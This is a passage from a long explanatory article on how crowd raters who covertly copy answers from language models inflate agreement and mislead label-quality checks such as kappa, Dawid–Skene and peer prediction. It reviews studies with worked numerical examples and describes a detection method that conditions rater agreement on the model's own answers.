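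The team then asked how many of GPT-4's suggested labels the raters had also chosen:

| Raters who also chose the suggested label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions. The top row matters most in practice, because a label becomes official when three of five raters choose it. A majority of raters chose two in five of the labels GPT-4 suggested when they worked without help, and more than four in five when they could see the suggestions. Unanimous support was highest, at 38%, when the form already highlighted the suggested labels.

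The last figure, 38%, is the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that all five raters chose. It leaves out labels that raters agreed on without a suggestion from GPT-4 and cases where they agreed that a label didn't apply, so it is not a substitute for kappa or alpha. But the unaided group judged the same excerpts, so the measure does show that seeing particular labels led raters to converge on them.

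The raters don't seem to have accepted suggestions carelessly, and a requester could have checked their attention, speed and confidence and found nothing wrong. Even though the suggested labels were highlighted, 62% of them were left out by at least one of the five raters. Raters failed 11.6% of the questions that tested basic understanding, with no significant difference between those who had help and those who didn't. Unaided raters took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, while those with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, partly because they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Raters with suggestions also felt more confident in their answers.

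Schroeder and colleagues then used these labels as answer keys to evaluate GPT-4, as a developer might. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds most of the labels in the key and adds few others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when the key came from unaided raters and 0.79 when it came from raters who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the improvement came entirely from the change in the key.

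The same thing happened with Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, whose F1 score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the answer key came from raters who had seen Llama's suggestions. GPT-4's score tended to rise more on labels where it had originally disagreed more with unaided raters, though not on every one. It rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for "health education and support", but stayed at 0.81 for "discussion of post-pandemic future", where GPT-4 already matched unaided raters well.

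The suggestions could also change a researcher's conclusions about the conversations. When raters worked unaided, a majority agreed on only four excerpts in which someone described basing vaccine decisions on data, making this the rarest personal motivation. When raters could see GPT-4's plain list, they applied the label to 19 excerpts, tying it for second most common. A health department might choose a different way to persuade people depending on which set of labels it read.

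The suggestions may have improved the labels. Unaided raters had only low to medium agreement on this task, and some may have missed labels that GPT-4 identified. GPT-4 and Llama also matched each other better than either matched the unaided majority, with an F1 score of 0.62. Both models may have identified something that people overlooked, or both may have interpreted the labels differently from people. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have needed a reference standard produced independently of the models and the raters. Without one, the experiment shows that the suggestions moved the labels toward the model, but not whether the new labels were more accurate.

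The experiment above used different people to work with and without suggestions, but Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, had the same people do both. Their raters labeled English social media comments about the housing market for how concerned each writer was and what the writer thought made housing more or less affordable. They worked alone in the first round and corrected a language model's labels in the second. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and some labels became more or less common.

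Because the same people labeled in both rounds, the increase in agreement can't be explained by one group being more careful than the other. But the assisted round came second, so practice may have contributed. The language model's own labels didn't shift similarly between the rounds, which suggests that differences in the comments didn't cause the changes in the human labels. Francis and colleagues conclude that the raters' views had converged and that the labels reflected less of each rater's own judgment.

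### When suggestions help, and who corrects the wrong ones

Higher agreement isn't always a bad sign. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) asked 18 volunteers to divide videos into segments and mark each segment as normal or abnormal. Six volunteers labeled each of the 30 videos, three with suggested segments and three without. The suggestions came from a smaller system that matches images with text, not from a chatbot.

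The suggestions reduced the average labeling time from 190 to 146 seconds. Consistency among raters rose from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The team also compared each rater with the consensus of all six. Raters who had help matched it about as well (0.64) as those who didn't (0.63). The team concludes that the suggestions removed random differences over where an event begins and ends without distorting what people saw.

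This benefit is plausible, because two people may agree that a fight breaks out but mark its start three seconds apart, and a shared starting point would remove that difference. However, the team's check for distortion is weak, because three of the six raters behind the consensus had seen the suggestions. If the suggestions had led all three to the same mistake, only one other rater would have had to make it for the mistake to win a majority. A comparison with the unaided raters alone would have been a better test. Still, the increase in consistency was small, and there is no sign in the results that people moved toward the software as strongly as the raters in New York moved toward GPT-4.

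Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw a table with a suggested value and had to decide whether it was correct. The participants were told that the suggestions came from AI, but the researchers had written them by hand to control the mistakes. Experts had already worked out the right answers, which gave the experiment an independent answer key.

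How often raters corrected an error depended on its type. They corrected 82% of suggestions with a misspelled or invented number and about 77% of those that used the wrong year or category from the table, but only 31% of those where seeing the mistake required understanding the labeling rules.

A majority vote widens this difference. If five raters work separately and each catches errors at these average rates, a majority would accept about 4% of the wrong numbers, which are obvious mistakes, but about 82% of the suggestions that broke a rule, which are subtler. Raters would often agree strongly on the mistakes that stayed in the dataset.

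People with favorable attitudes toward AI overlooked more wrong suggestions. Skeptics caught more and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected some correct suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate raters made no clear difference. People rejected slightly fewer suggestions when they had to supply the right value after each rejection.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions. Some raters who accepted a rule-breaking value might have chosen it on their own, because the rules were hard to apply. The 31% figure therefore measures how often raters caught a subtle mistake in a suggestion, not how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

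### How far open assistance predicts covert use

Covert users may rely on a model more heavily than raters who see suggestions on a form, because covert users are often trying to save time. On Prolific, workers who admitted using a model finished their summaries in 22% less time than the others, whereas the suggestions in the New York experiment didn't speed raters up. The tasks were different, but we would expect this contrast if covert users skip more of the work.

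People who choose to use a model may be less likely to notice its mistakes. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that workers who often used ChatGPT in daily life were more likely to use it for the task. If these workers also tend to think well of AI, the findings of Beck and colleagues suggest that they would overlook more of its errors. Neither team tested whether people who choose to use a model miss more of its errors.

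Covert use usually involves only some of the raters, whereas open assistance shows everyone the suggestions. If a third of raters secretly copied every answer from the same language model, two randomly chosen raters would both be copying only 11% of the time, so agreement across the whole project would rise much less than if everyone copied. But copiers would still form a majority in about 21% of five-person groups, where the model would effectively decide the official labels.

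Covert users may also receive different answers from one another, because each makes their own query and may use a different product. Carol, for example, used one model to write scenarios and another to create the accompanying files. Schroeder and colleagues instead queried GPT-4 once for each excerpt and showed the same list to everyone in a group. The F1 score of 0.62 between GPT-4 and Llama gives a rough idea of how much two models can differ on a subjective task, though both are now old and the figure may not hold for current models.

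The answers might still be fairly similar, because raters who paste the same instructions and the same item into the same chatbot are asking it nearly the same question. In the 2023 study, workers often copied the task instructions, and Veselovsky and colleagues suspected that many had used them as a prompt. Even if raters used different chatbots, the tests by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues suggest that the chatbots would make many of the same errors.

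The experiments with open assistance are therefore better evidence that a shared model raises agreement than of how much secret use would raise it. The increase from 8% to 38% in unanimous support is probably larger than we would see in a project where a few raters consult different chatbots. The effect could be larger still if nearly everyone pastes the requester's instructions into the same chatbot and submits whatever label it returns.

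## Which checks based on the raters' answers alone are fooled?

Copying from a shared language model can mislead nearly every check that uses only the raters' answers, including several more elaborate than kappa and alpha. Most of these checks compare a rater's answers with other raters' answers or with the same rater's earlier ones. Copying tends to increase both kinds of agreement, whether or not the model is right.

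### Unanimous labels

Requesters may accept a label without further review when every rater chose it. Suppose five raters judge a yes-or-no item, and each is right 75% of the time, or with odds of 3 to 1. If their errors are independent, the odds multiply, so a label that all five chose is right with odds of 3⁵, or 243, to 1, which is a probability of 99.6%. If all five copied the same answer from a model that is right 75% of the time, the probability is still 75%.

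When each rater copies half of their answers from this model, the odds that a unanimous label is correct are about 16 to 1. The share of items with a unanimous label rises from 24% to 41%, and the share with a unanimous wrong label rises from 0.1% to 2.4%. A requester who reviews only disputed items will never see these errors.

### Estimating each rater's accuracy

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight. Dawid–Skene estimation, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate. The difficulty is that the requester needs the true labels to measure the raters' accuracy, and needs the raters' accuracy to infer the true labels. Dawid and Skene's solution is to estimate both together. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label videos of people by how bored or engaged they looked, describes the steps roughly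 as follows:

1. Guess the true label of each item from the raters' labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses to estimate their error rates.
3. Work out the likeliest labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle or a set number of rounds has passed.

Dawid–Skene's key assumption, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, is conditional independence. The method can work very well when this assumption holds. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated raters who voted independently, some of them adversarial. It recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. Without the adversarial raters, its advantage was still at least three points.

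But the method has no outside standard of accuracy. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) calls its use of agreement between raters "a popularity contest for labels". If several raters copy the same language model, the method can choose their labels because they match, even if they are wrong.

Suppose the same five raters label every item. Three copy every answer from a model that is right 65% of the time, and two honest raters work alone and are each right 75% of the time. The three copiers always agree, so they form the majority on every item, and the first guess at the truth is the model's answer. The copiers match this guess every time, while an honest rater matches it on only 57.5% of items, as in the earlier example with a 65% model.

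| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three copiers | 65% | 100% |
| Two honest raters | 75% | 57.5% |

In the next step, the copiers receive even more weight, so the labels don't change and the procedure stops. A requester who dismissed everyone with an estimated accuracy below 60% would lose the two best raters and keep the three copiers. The final labels would be right 65% of the time. If the requester had counted the three copiers as one rater and taken the majority of the resulting three votes, the labels would have been right 81% of the time.

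Starting Dawid–Skene from a different guess is unlikely to help. *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) notes that the method is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, a solution that further rounds would not change. This may not be the best solution available, so a careful requester might run the method several times and keep the result that fits the labels best. In this example, however, the wrong solution fits much better than the truth. Three independent raters who are each 65% accurate would all agree on only 32% of items, but these three agree on every item. Under the method's assumption of independence, the best explanation for their perfect agreement is that they never make mistakes.

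Copiers can determine the labels without being a majority. If two raters copy and three work alone, each copier matches the first majority vote on 84% of items and each honest rater on 73%. When these rates are used as estimates of accuracy, they favor the copiers' answer by odds of about 28 to 21 even if all three honest raters reject it, so the model's answer becomes the official label on every item. In a large project, where each rater shares items with many colleagues, the outcome would depend on how many of those colleagues also copy.

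### Looking for dependence in the labels

Requesters can also stop assuming that raters are independent and use the labels to estimate which raters tend to vote together. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) did this with six language models that judged whether passages were relevant to a question, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were correct. For each pair of judges, the method adds a number for how strongly their votes go together, and this number can vary with the true label.

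| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Allowing for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 68% |

The method used only the judges' votes, so votes alone can contain useful information about dependence. Balasubramanian and colleagues also show that knowing each rater's error rates isn't always enough to calculate how likely a label is to be correct. In their constructed example with three raters, a calculation that assumes independence gives one label a probability of 97%, when the correct probability is 4%. The example is extreme, because two of the three raters usually vote for the wrong label, but the error comes entirely from ignoring how their votes are related.

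In the example with three copiers and two honest raters, a requester who knew which raters had copied could work out everyone's accuracy from the labels. On kappa's scale, the honest raters' agreement with each other is 0.25, and each honest rater's agreement with the copiers is 0.15. If the honest raters' errors are independent of each other and of the model's, then h² = 0.25 and hm = 0.15, so h = 0.5 and m = 0.3. These values correspond to accuracies of 75% for the honest raters and 65% for the model.

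However, the same labels would appear if the three raters who always agree were always right, and the other two were poor raters who shared some of their mistakes, perhaps because they discussed the items. The requester can't tell from the labels which explanation is correct, and has to know or assume which raters worked independently. Perfect agreement on a difficult task would make most requesters suspicious, but they would be less likely to notice raters who copied only some of their answers.

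Shared mistakes are a more specific sign of copying. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) estimates, for each pair of workers, how likely it is that they worked independently or that one copied the other. It assumes that independent workers are equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. If a question has 20 wrong answers, two independent workers who both get it wrong would then rarely choose the same one, so repeated matches suggest copying. But when a question has only two possible answers, two honest raters who both get it wrong will always match.

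Even with many possible answers, the requester needs to know which answers are mistakes. The 2019 method estimates the correct answers as it runs. If it started from a majority vote dominated by copiers, it would count their shared mistakes as correct.

### Paying raters to agree

Peer prediction scores raters by how informative their answers are about other raters' answers, so a requester can pay for good work without knowing the correct answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, Miller and colleagues introduced the idea in 2005, but their method required the requester to know in advance how the raters' judgments were related. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh removed this requirement for yes-or-no questions by using each rater's answers to many items.

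In a common version, a rater earns a bonus for agreeing with a colleague on the same item and pays a penalty for agreeing with the colleague's answer to a different item. A rater who answers "yes" to everything gains nothing, because they agree with the colleague about as often on different items as on the same one. Raters who judge the items carefully should agree more often on the same item than on different ones.

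The average reward is therefore agreement on the same item minus agreement on different items. When half the true answers are "yes", agreement on different items is 50%, and the reward is half of kappa. Two honest raters with an accuracy of 75% agree on 62.5% of items, so each earns 0.125 per item. Two raters who copy the same model agree on every item, so each earns 0.5. They earn more because the reward measures how closely two raters' answers vary together from item to item.

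A lone copier can still earn less than an honest rater. If the model is right 65% of the time, a copier paired with an honest rater earns 0.075, less than the 0.125 they would earn by rating honestly. But once more than about 11% of a rater's colleagues copy, copying pays better on average, even before counting the time it saves. In the group of three copiers and two honest raters, a copier would earn about 0.29 per item and an honest rater about 0.09.

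In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) showed that this problem isn't specific to one formula. Their main example is students grading each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but students can see its length or number of grammatical errors at a glance. Students who all grade by length can agree closely even if length has nothing to do with quality.

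In their proof, careful reading and a quick glance produce equally strong patterns of agreement. A payment rule that uses only the students' reports must then pay the same for both, so the students are all better off glancing, which takes no work. This applies to any rule that doesn't require the requester to know beforehand how the careful judgments are distributed. On some tasks, careful readers may agree so much more often that the extra pay makes up for the effort, but no such rule can guarantee this for every task. Using a language model is a particularly profitable shortcut when it gives everyone nearly the same answer.

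Gao and colleagues review earlier experiments with people. Participants reported truthfully in some, but in another they colluded on answers that carried no information.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) adds that peer prediction can discourage experts who know the right answer but expect less informed colleagues to disagree. It proposes asking raters to predict what someone who made less effort would answer, because people who know a subject well often know the common mistakes too. But raters who can consult a chatbot could probably ask it for this prediction as well. Zhang and colleagues instead include the model's own answers in the calculation, so their check doesn't rely on the raters' answers alone.

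### Asking the same rater twice

A requester can also check each rater's consistency without comparing them with other raters. This is attractive for preference data, where two careful people may prefer different answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose showing a rater some of the same comparisons twice and checking whether the choices match. They found that comparing a rater with an expert would require 100 to 500 checked items on three of four preference datasets, because many of the choices were close. Checking repeats needed fewer items in many cases.

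The calculation assumes that a rater either considers an item carefully or picks at random. Suppose someone considers 80% of items carefully and repeats their choice on 95% of those. On the remaining 20%, random choices match half the time, so the overall match rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86%. The requester can work backward from the 86% match rate to the 80% of items considered carefully.

A rater who copies the model's answers fits neither description. If the model gives the same answer to 95% of repeated queries, this rater's choices match 95% of the time, and the formula implies that the rater carefully considered every item. If the model always gives the same answer, the rater looks even more dependable than a careful person.

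In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) measured consistency without having raters label any item twice. They gave a language model, Mistral-7B, ten of a rater's own labels for offensive comments and had it predict the rest. They treated raters whose labels it predicted poorly as inconsistent and removed them. Their main cutoff, an F1 score of 0.45, kept about 70% of raters in one dataset and 55% in the other.

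Dutta and colleagues meant their check to protect unusual opinions, because checks based on agreement can remove a sincere minority, such as the few raters from one side of a war when most come from the other. But a language model can probably predict another language model's labels fairly well, so a rater who copied every label from one might pass easily. They didn't test this.

Their evidence that the method improves data has a related weakness. After they removed the inconsistent raters, Mistral-7B became better at predicting the majority label among Democrats, Republicans and independents. For Democrats in the larger dataset, its F1 score was 0.696, compared with 0.669 when they removed raters with an agreement-based method. But their own method removes raters whose labels Mistral-7B predicts poorly, so we should expect some improvement on this test, and a dataset full of copied labels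 might score even higher.

Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, instead treats high consistency as a possible sign that a model produced the labels. Shvets divided translations of three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the function of each segment with one of seven terms, such as "exchange" or "disruption". Shvets labeled each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Three language models, from the Claude, Gemini and Qwen families, each did the same task ten times.

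Shvets compared the repeated labels and found a kappa of 0.17 to 0.29 for the human and 0.50 to 0.85 for the models. In all three myths, the human was much more consistent about where segments began, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73, so Shvets suggests looking for labels that are as stable as the boundaries.

The study covered three texts and one expert, who also invented the labeling scheme. The expert's readings were months apart, while the models' runs were almost simultaneous, which probably explains part of the difference in consistency. On one myth, Gemini's gap between boundaries and labels was about as large as the expert's. The study included no raters who had copied from a model.

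The finding is still a reason not to treat high consistency as proof of careful work. A rater who repeats an easy choice tells the requester little, since almost anyone would do the same. It is stranger for a rater to repeat every choice across many close calls, especially after several weeks. But a requester couldn't say how much repetition is too much without knowing how often honest raters change their minds on the same items.

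### When more reviews cannot help

A requester who doubts a label can ask more people to review it. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) explains when this fails. Its method, also called JABER, tracks whether the current label is correct and whether a lasting bias influences the reviewers. A language model that several reviewers consult could create such a bias by leading one reviewer after another to approve the same wrong label.

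Suppose that, without the bias, a reviewer approves a correct label 75% of the time and a wrong one 25% of the time. A requester who treats the reviews as independent multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 3 after every approval and divides them by 3 after every rejection. Suppose the label is wrong, but the bias leads reviewers to approve it 75% of the time. Twenty reviews would typically produce 15 approvals and 5 rejections. Starting from even odds, the requester would put the odds that the wrong label is correct at 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

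Yang and colleagues prove that when the bias makes reviewers more likely to approve the wrong label than to reject it, confidence in that label approaches certainty as reviews accumulate.

Allowing for the bias prevents this false certainty but doesn't show whether the label is correct. In the example, reviewers approve a label equally often when it is wrong but the bias supports it and when it is correct and there is no bias. No number of reviews can distinguish these two cases, though reviews can rule out the other two, a wrong label without the bias and a correct label that the bias also supports. If the requester started with a 50% chance that the label was correct and a 25% chance that the bias was present, the probability that the label is correct would settle at 75%, whether there were 200 reviews or 20,000. When the two approval rates are close but not equal, reviews can eventually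 separate the cases, but halving the difference between the rates means about four times as many reviews are needed.

Real AI judges can come very close to this situation. Yang and colleagues examined recorded judgments from LLMBar, a test of how well language models compare answers. In the test's adversarial part, later judgments supported a correct initial choice 68.8% of the time and an incorrect one 68.5% of the time. Another supporting judgment was therefore almost no help in telling whether the choice was right.

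A fresh label can help when another review can't, provided the bias doesn't affect the fresh label in the same way. Suppose a new rater works alone and is right 75% of the time. Their label will match the current label with probability 75% if the current label is correct and 25% if it is wrong. If the requester was 75% confident in the current label after the reviews, a match would raise that confidence to 90% and a mismatch would lower it to 50%. But if the new rater consults the same model, their label will match whether or not the current label is correct, so the match tells the requester nothing new.

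In a test with 40 factual claims, Yang and colleagues gave the AI reviewers and relabelers a shared background text that could be misleading. For one claim, the text gave the wrong publication date for *The Hobbit*. A review and a fresh label both supported the wrong answer, and JABER gave this answer a 75.6% chance of being correct. JABER then requested a final judgment from a model that hadn't seen the background text and searched for evidence itself, and that model corrected the label.

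JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, while a version that treated reviews as independent made one. With only 40 claims, that difference is weak evidence. A version that tracked the label and the bias separately, without recording how they were related, also made no errors, but its total cost was 2.7% higher than JABER's.

In simulations, Yang and colleagues measured the combined cost of checking labels and making mistakes. When mistakes were expensive, JABER cost on average 4.65% less than the version with separate estimates and 10.05% less than a version that planned only one step ahead. In the main simulations with expensive mistakes, it accepted wrong labels in 4% to 10% of cases, compared with 11% to 17% when it treated reviews as independent. When mistakes were cheaper, it accepted wrong labels at least as often, because it saved money by checking less.

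To use JABER, a requester also has to estimate how reliable each kind of check is and how strongly the bias affects it. For the test with factual claims, Yang and colleagues estimated both from 16 other claims whose correct labels they knew.

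## Can comparing the raters' answers with the model's own reveal the copying?

Comparing the raters' answers with the model's own can often reveal the copying, if the requester queries the same model as the copiers and most raters are honest. The model's answers provide information that the raters' labels lack, and are usually inexpensive to obtain.

Rejecting raters whose labels match the model's too often can also reject honest ones, because accurate raters often match an accurate model without copying it. If a rater and a model are each right 75% of the time, and the rater copies half their answers from the model, their labels match on 81% of items. An honest rater who is right 95% of the time would match a model that is right 85% of the time almost exactly as often.

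*Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a better comparison, which tests whether raters agree with one another more than the model's answers can explain. The details and figures below come from the preprint, whose title uses "corrupted" instead of "contaminated".

### How the method works

Ordinary peer prediction rewards raters for agreeing more often on the same item than on different items. Zhang and colleagues make the same comparison, but only among items to which the model gave the same answer. For yes-or-no questions, the procedure is as follows:

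1. The requester has the model label some or all of the items, then sorts them into a "yes" group and a "no" group by the model's answer.
2. For each item in a group that a rater labeled, the requester picks a random colleague who labeled it too. The rater gains a point if their labels agree.
3. The requester picks another item from the same group that this colleague labeled. The rater loses a point if their own label on the original item agrees with the colleague's label on the other item.
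4. The requester averages the points within each group, then averages the groups, giving more weight to the larger one.

Raters who copy everything answer "yes" to every item the model answered "yes" to. Within that group, their answers match just as often on different items as on the same item, so they score zero. Honest raters can score above zero because the model is wrong about some items in the group. They tend to answer "no" to those items, so their labels still vary together.

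For questions with more than two possible answers, the requester can learn from the data which labels count as agreement. Within each group, two labels agree if raters give them to the same item more often than they would by chance. On a five-point scale, for example, "A is slightly better" and "A is clearly better" might count as agreement.

### A worked example

Suppose, as before, that half the true answers are "yes", the raters and the model are each right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model always gives the same answer to the same question. It answers "yes" to 800 of 1,600 items, and the true answer is "yes" for 600 of those 800.

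Two honest raters would label the 800 items like this:

| | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on the same item | 350 | 150 | 62.5% |
| Labels on different items, per 800 pairs | 312.5 | 112.5 | 53.1% |

Each honest rater therefore scores 0.625 − 0.531, or about 0.094. The "no" group gives the same result. Two raters who copied everything would agree on 100% of pairs in both rows and score zero.

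The score estimates half of a quantity called conditional mutual information, which measures how strongly two raters' labels are related once we know the model's answer:

I = Σ_z P(z) × Σ_a,b |P(a, b given z) − P(a given z) × P(b given z)|

Here z is the model's answer, and a and b are the two raters' labels. The first probability inside the vertical bars is how often the labels occur together on the same item. The product is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated within the group. The formula adds up the absolute differences and averages over the model's answers.

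In the "yes" group, both honest raters say "yes" on 43.75% of items, compared with 62.5% × 62.5% = 39.06% if their labels were unrelated. The difference of 0.0469 is the same size for the other three combinations of labels, so the total is 0.1875. The algorithm's score is half of this because it counts only the extra agreement, while the formula also counts the equal shortfall in disagreement.

| Value of I | Without sorting | Sorted by the model's answer |
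|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| One honest rater and one full copier | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two full copiers | 1 | 0 |

Sorting reverses the ranking of copiers and honest raters. The honest raters lose a quarter of their score, because part of their agreement was on things the model also got right.

A rater's score on this scale falls in proportion to the share of answers they copy. Someone who copies half their answers, chosen at random, scores 0.094 when compared with honest colleagues, half of what an honest rater scores.

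### What the method assumes

The requester can protect against every kind of copying only if their sample of the model's answers accounts for everything the copiers get from the model. Given that sample, a copier's answer must provide almost no further information about the truth or about another copier's answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that honest reporting then earns at least as much as any other strategy, apart from a small error.

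They tested this assumption with five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small models from the Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. Each model labeled every item three times. One set of answers served as the requester's sample and the other two as the answers of two copiers. The assumption failed even when all three sets came from the same model, because the two copiers' answers remained related after the team accounted for the requester's sample.

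Protecting against simple copying, where raters never mix their own judgment with the model's on a single item, requires much less. Two honest raters' answers only need to have more in common, beyond what the requester's sample accounts for, than the answers of two copiers or of a copier and an honest rater.

This weaker condition generally held when the requester sampled the same model that the copiers used. The results for GPT-4 show one exception:

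| Value of I, given a separate GPT-4 answer | Two GPT-4 answers | Two human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the comment hateful? | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Is the comment offensive? | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Is the comment toxic? | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Which chatbot answer is better? | 0.26 | 0.23 |

When choosing between chatbot answers, two raters who copied GPT-4 would make choices with more in common than two who worked honestly, even after the requester accounted for a sample of GPT-4's own choices. This was the only exception among the model combinations the team tested, but it involved the strongest model and the kind of data developers use to train chatbots. Raters paid by this score would earn more if they all copied GPT-4 than if they all worked honestly.

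Random variation in the model's answers could produce this result. Suppose the model usually gives the same answer to a question but occasionally gives the opposite one. If the requester gets the unusual answer while two copiers get the usual one, the copiers will agree with each other and disagree with the requester's sample, as two honest raters might.

We can add this variation to the worked example, where s is again the chance that two queries give the same answer:

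| s | Two copiers | One copier and one honest rater | Two honest raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 85% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Two copiers score higher than two honest raters once s falls below 87.5%. A copier whose colleagues are all honest still scores lower than they do. At s = 85%, copying raises a rater's score only if more than about 45% of their colleagues also copy. Without sorting, it would raise the score as soon as any colleague copied.

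Zhang and colleagues sorted items by a single answer from the model. The requester could reduce this problem by querying the model several times per item and sorting by its most common answer. The copiers' answers would then have less in common within each group.

### Tests with simulated copiers

Datasets don't normally record who cheated, so Zhang and colleagues took existing labels and replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters. One dataset contained 3,459 social media comments about political news. Five Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether each comment was hateful, offensive or toxic, and workers had labeled 73 comments each on average. The other contained 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers. Two ordinary raters and two experts from Prolific had rated each comparison on a five-point scale, and raters had labeled about 180 comparisons each.

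In the team's tests, between 0% and 20% of the raters copied every answer from a language model. The team also added up to 20% who answered at random and up to 20% who gave the most common label on nine out of ten items. They then scored all the raters with several methods and checked how well each separated the original raters from the cheaters.

They measured this with AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen original rater has a higher score than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 1 means that every original rater scores above every cheater, 0.5 means that the score separates the two groups no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means that cheaters tend to score higher.

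The average AUCs when the copiers used GPT-4 were:

| Task | Raw agreement | Dawid–Skene | Ordinary peer prediction | Conditioned peer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Better chatbot answer | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The conditioned method did much better than the others on chatbot answers, but only slightly better than ordinary peer prediction on the comments. It was also more dependable. On chatbot answers, a tenth of its trials had an AUC below 0.77, while for the other methods in the table that cutoff was between 0.40 and 0.43. With those methods, an unlucky mix of cheaters could lead a requester to dismiss the honest raters first.

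The AUC was high on chatbot answers even though GPT-4 copiers shared more with one another there than people did. This is probably because at most a fifth of the raters copied GPT-4, so the algorithm mostly compared copiers with people who hadn't. The result doesn't show that the method would work on a project where half the raters copied.

The advantage on chatbot answers also depended on which model the copiers used:

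| Model used by the copiers | Dawid–Skene | Conditioned peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Dawid–Skene did as well as the conditioned method or better for the four weaker models, probably because raters who copied those models often disagreed with everyone else and looked careless. Raters who copied GPT-4 looked like good raters, because its choices were more closely related to the human choices than two experts' choices were to each other. The conditioned method therefore helps most when the model's choices are good enough to be mistaken for a person's, although the method was also least accurate in that case.

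An AUC of 0.85 would still lead to many false accusations. Suppose 150 of 1,000 raters cheat, and the scores of honest raters and cheaters follow bell curves of equal width. If the requester set the cutoff so that 5% of honest raters fell below it, they would catch about 64 cheaters and flag about 43 honest raters. The requester might reasonably treat a low score as a reason to check someone's work more closely, but not as proof of copying.

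Some of these apparent mistakes may be correct detections, because Zhang and colleagues counted every original rater as honest but acknowledge that some may have cheated. Some raters may also have received unusually hard items. The simulated copiers were easier to detect than many real ones would be, because they copied every answer.

### How many items the requester needs

The requester doesn't have to run the model on the whole dataset. With 15% of raters copying a model, detection generally improved as Zhang and colleagues increased the share of items the model labeled from 20% to 100%. Labeling half the items was enough to beat ordinary peer prediction in every test but one, which involved hateful comments and GPT-3.5. Where people and the model answered very differently, labeling 20% could be enough.

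Copying is also harder to detect when a rater has labeled few items, because chance has a large effect on short records. In the worked example, if the algorithm makes one comparison per item and all of a copier's colleagues are honest, the AUC is about 0.90 for raters with 180 items and 0.80 for those with 73. It falls to about 0.65 if the requester has model answers for only 15 of a rater's items. Someone who labels a few dozen items and leaves may never provide enough data for a reliable score.

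### A simpler score

Zhang and colleagues also tried counting how often two raters agree with each other but not with the model. This count is easier to calculate and explain, and it is zero for a rater who always matches the requester's sample. When the copiers used GPT-4, its average AUC was 0.89 on toxic comments and 0.70 on chatbot answers.

Its weakness is that it gives credit for any agreement against the model, including agreement by luck. In the worked example, where the model always repeats its answer, different raters would earn these scores when paired with an honest colleague:

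| Rater | Agreement against the model | Conditioned score, on the scale of I |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 18.75% | 0.1875 |
| Copies every answer | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 18.75% | 0 |
| Always contradicts the model | 37.5% | 0 |

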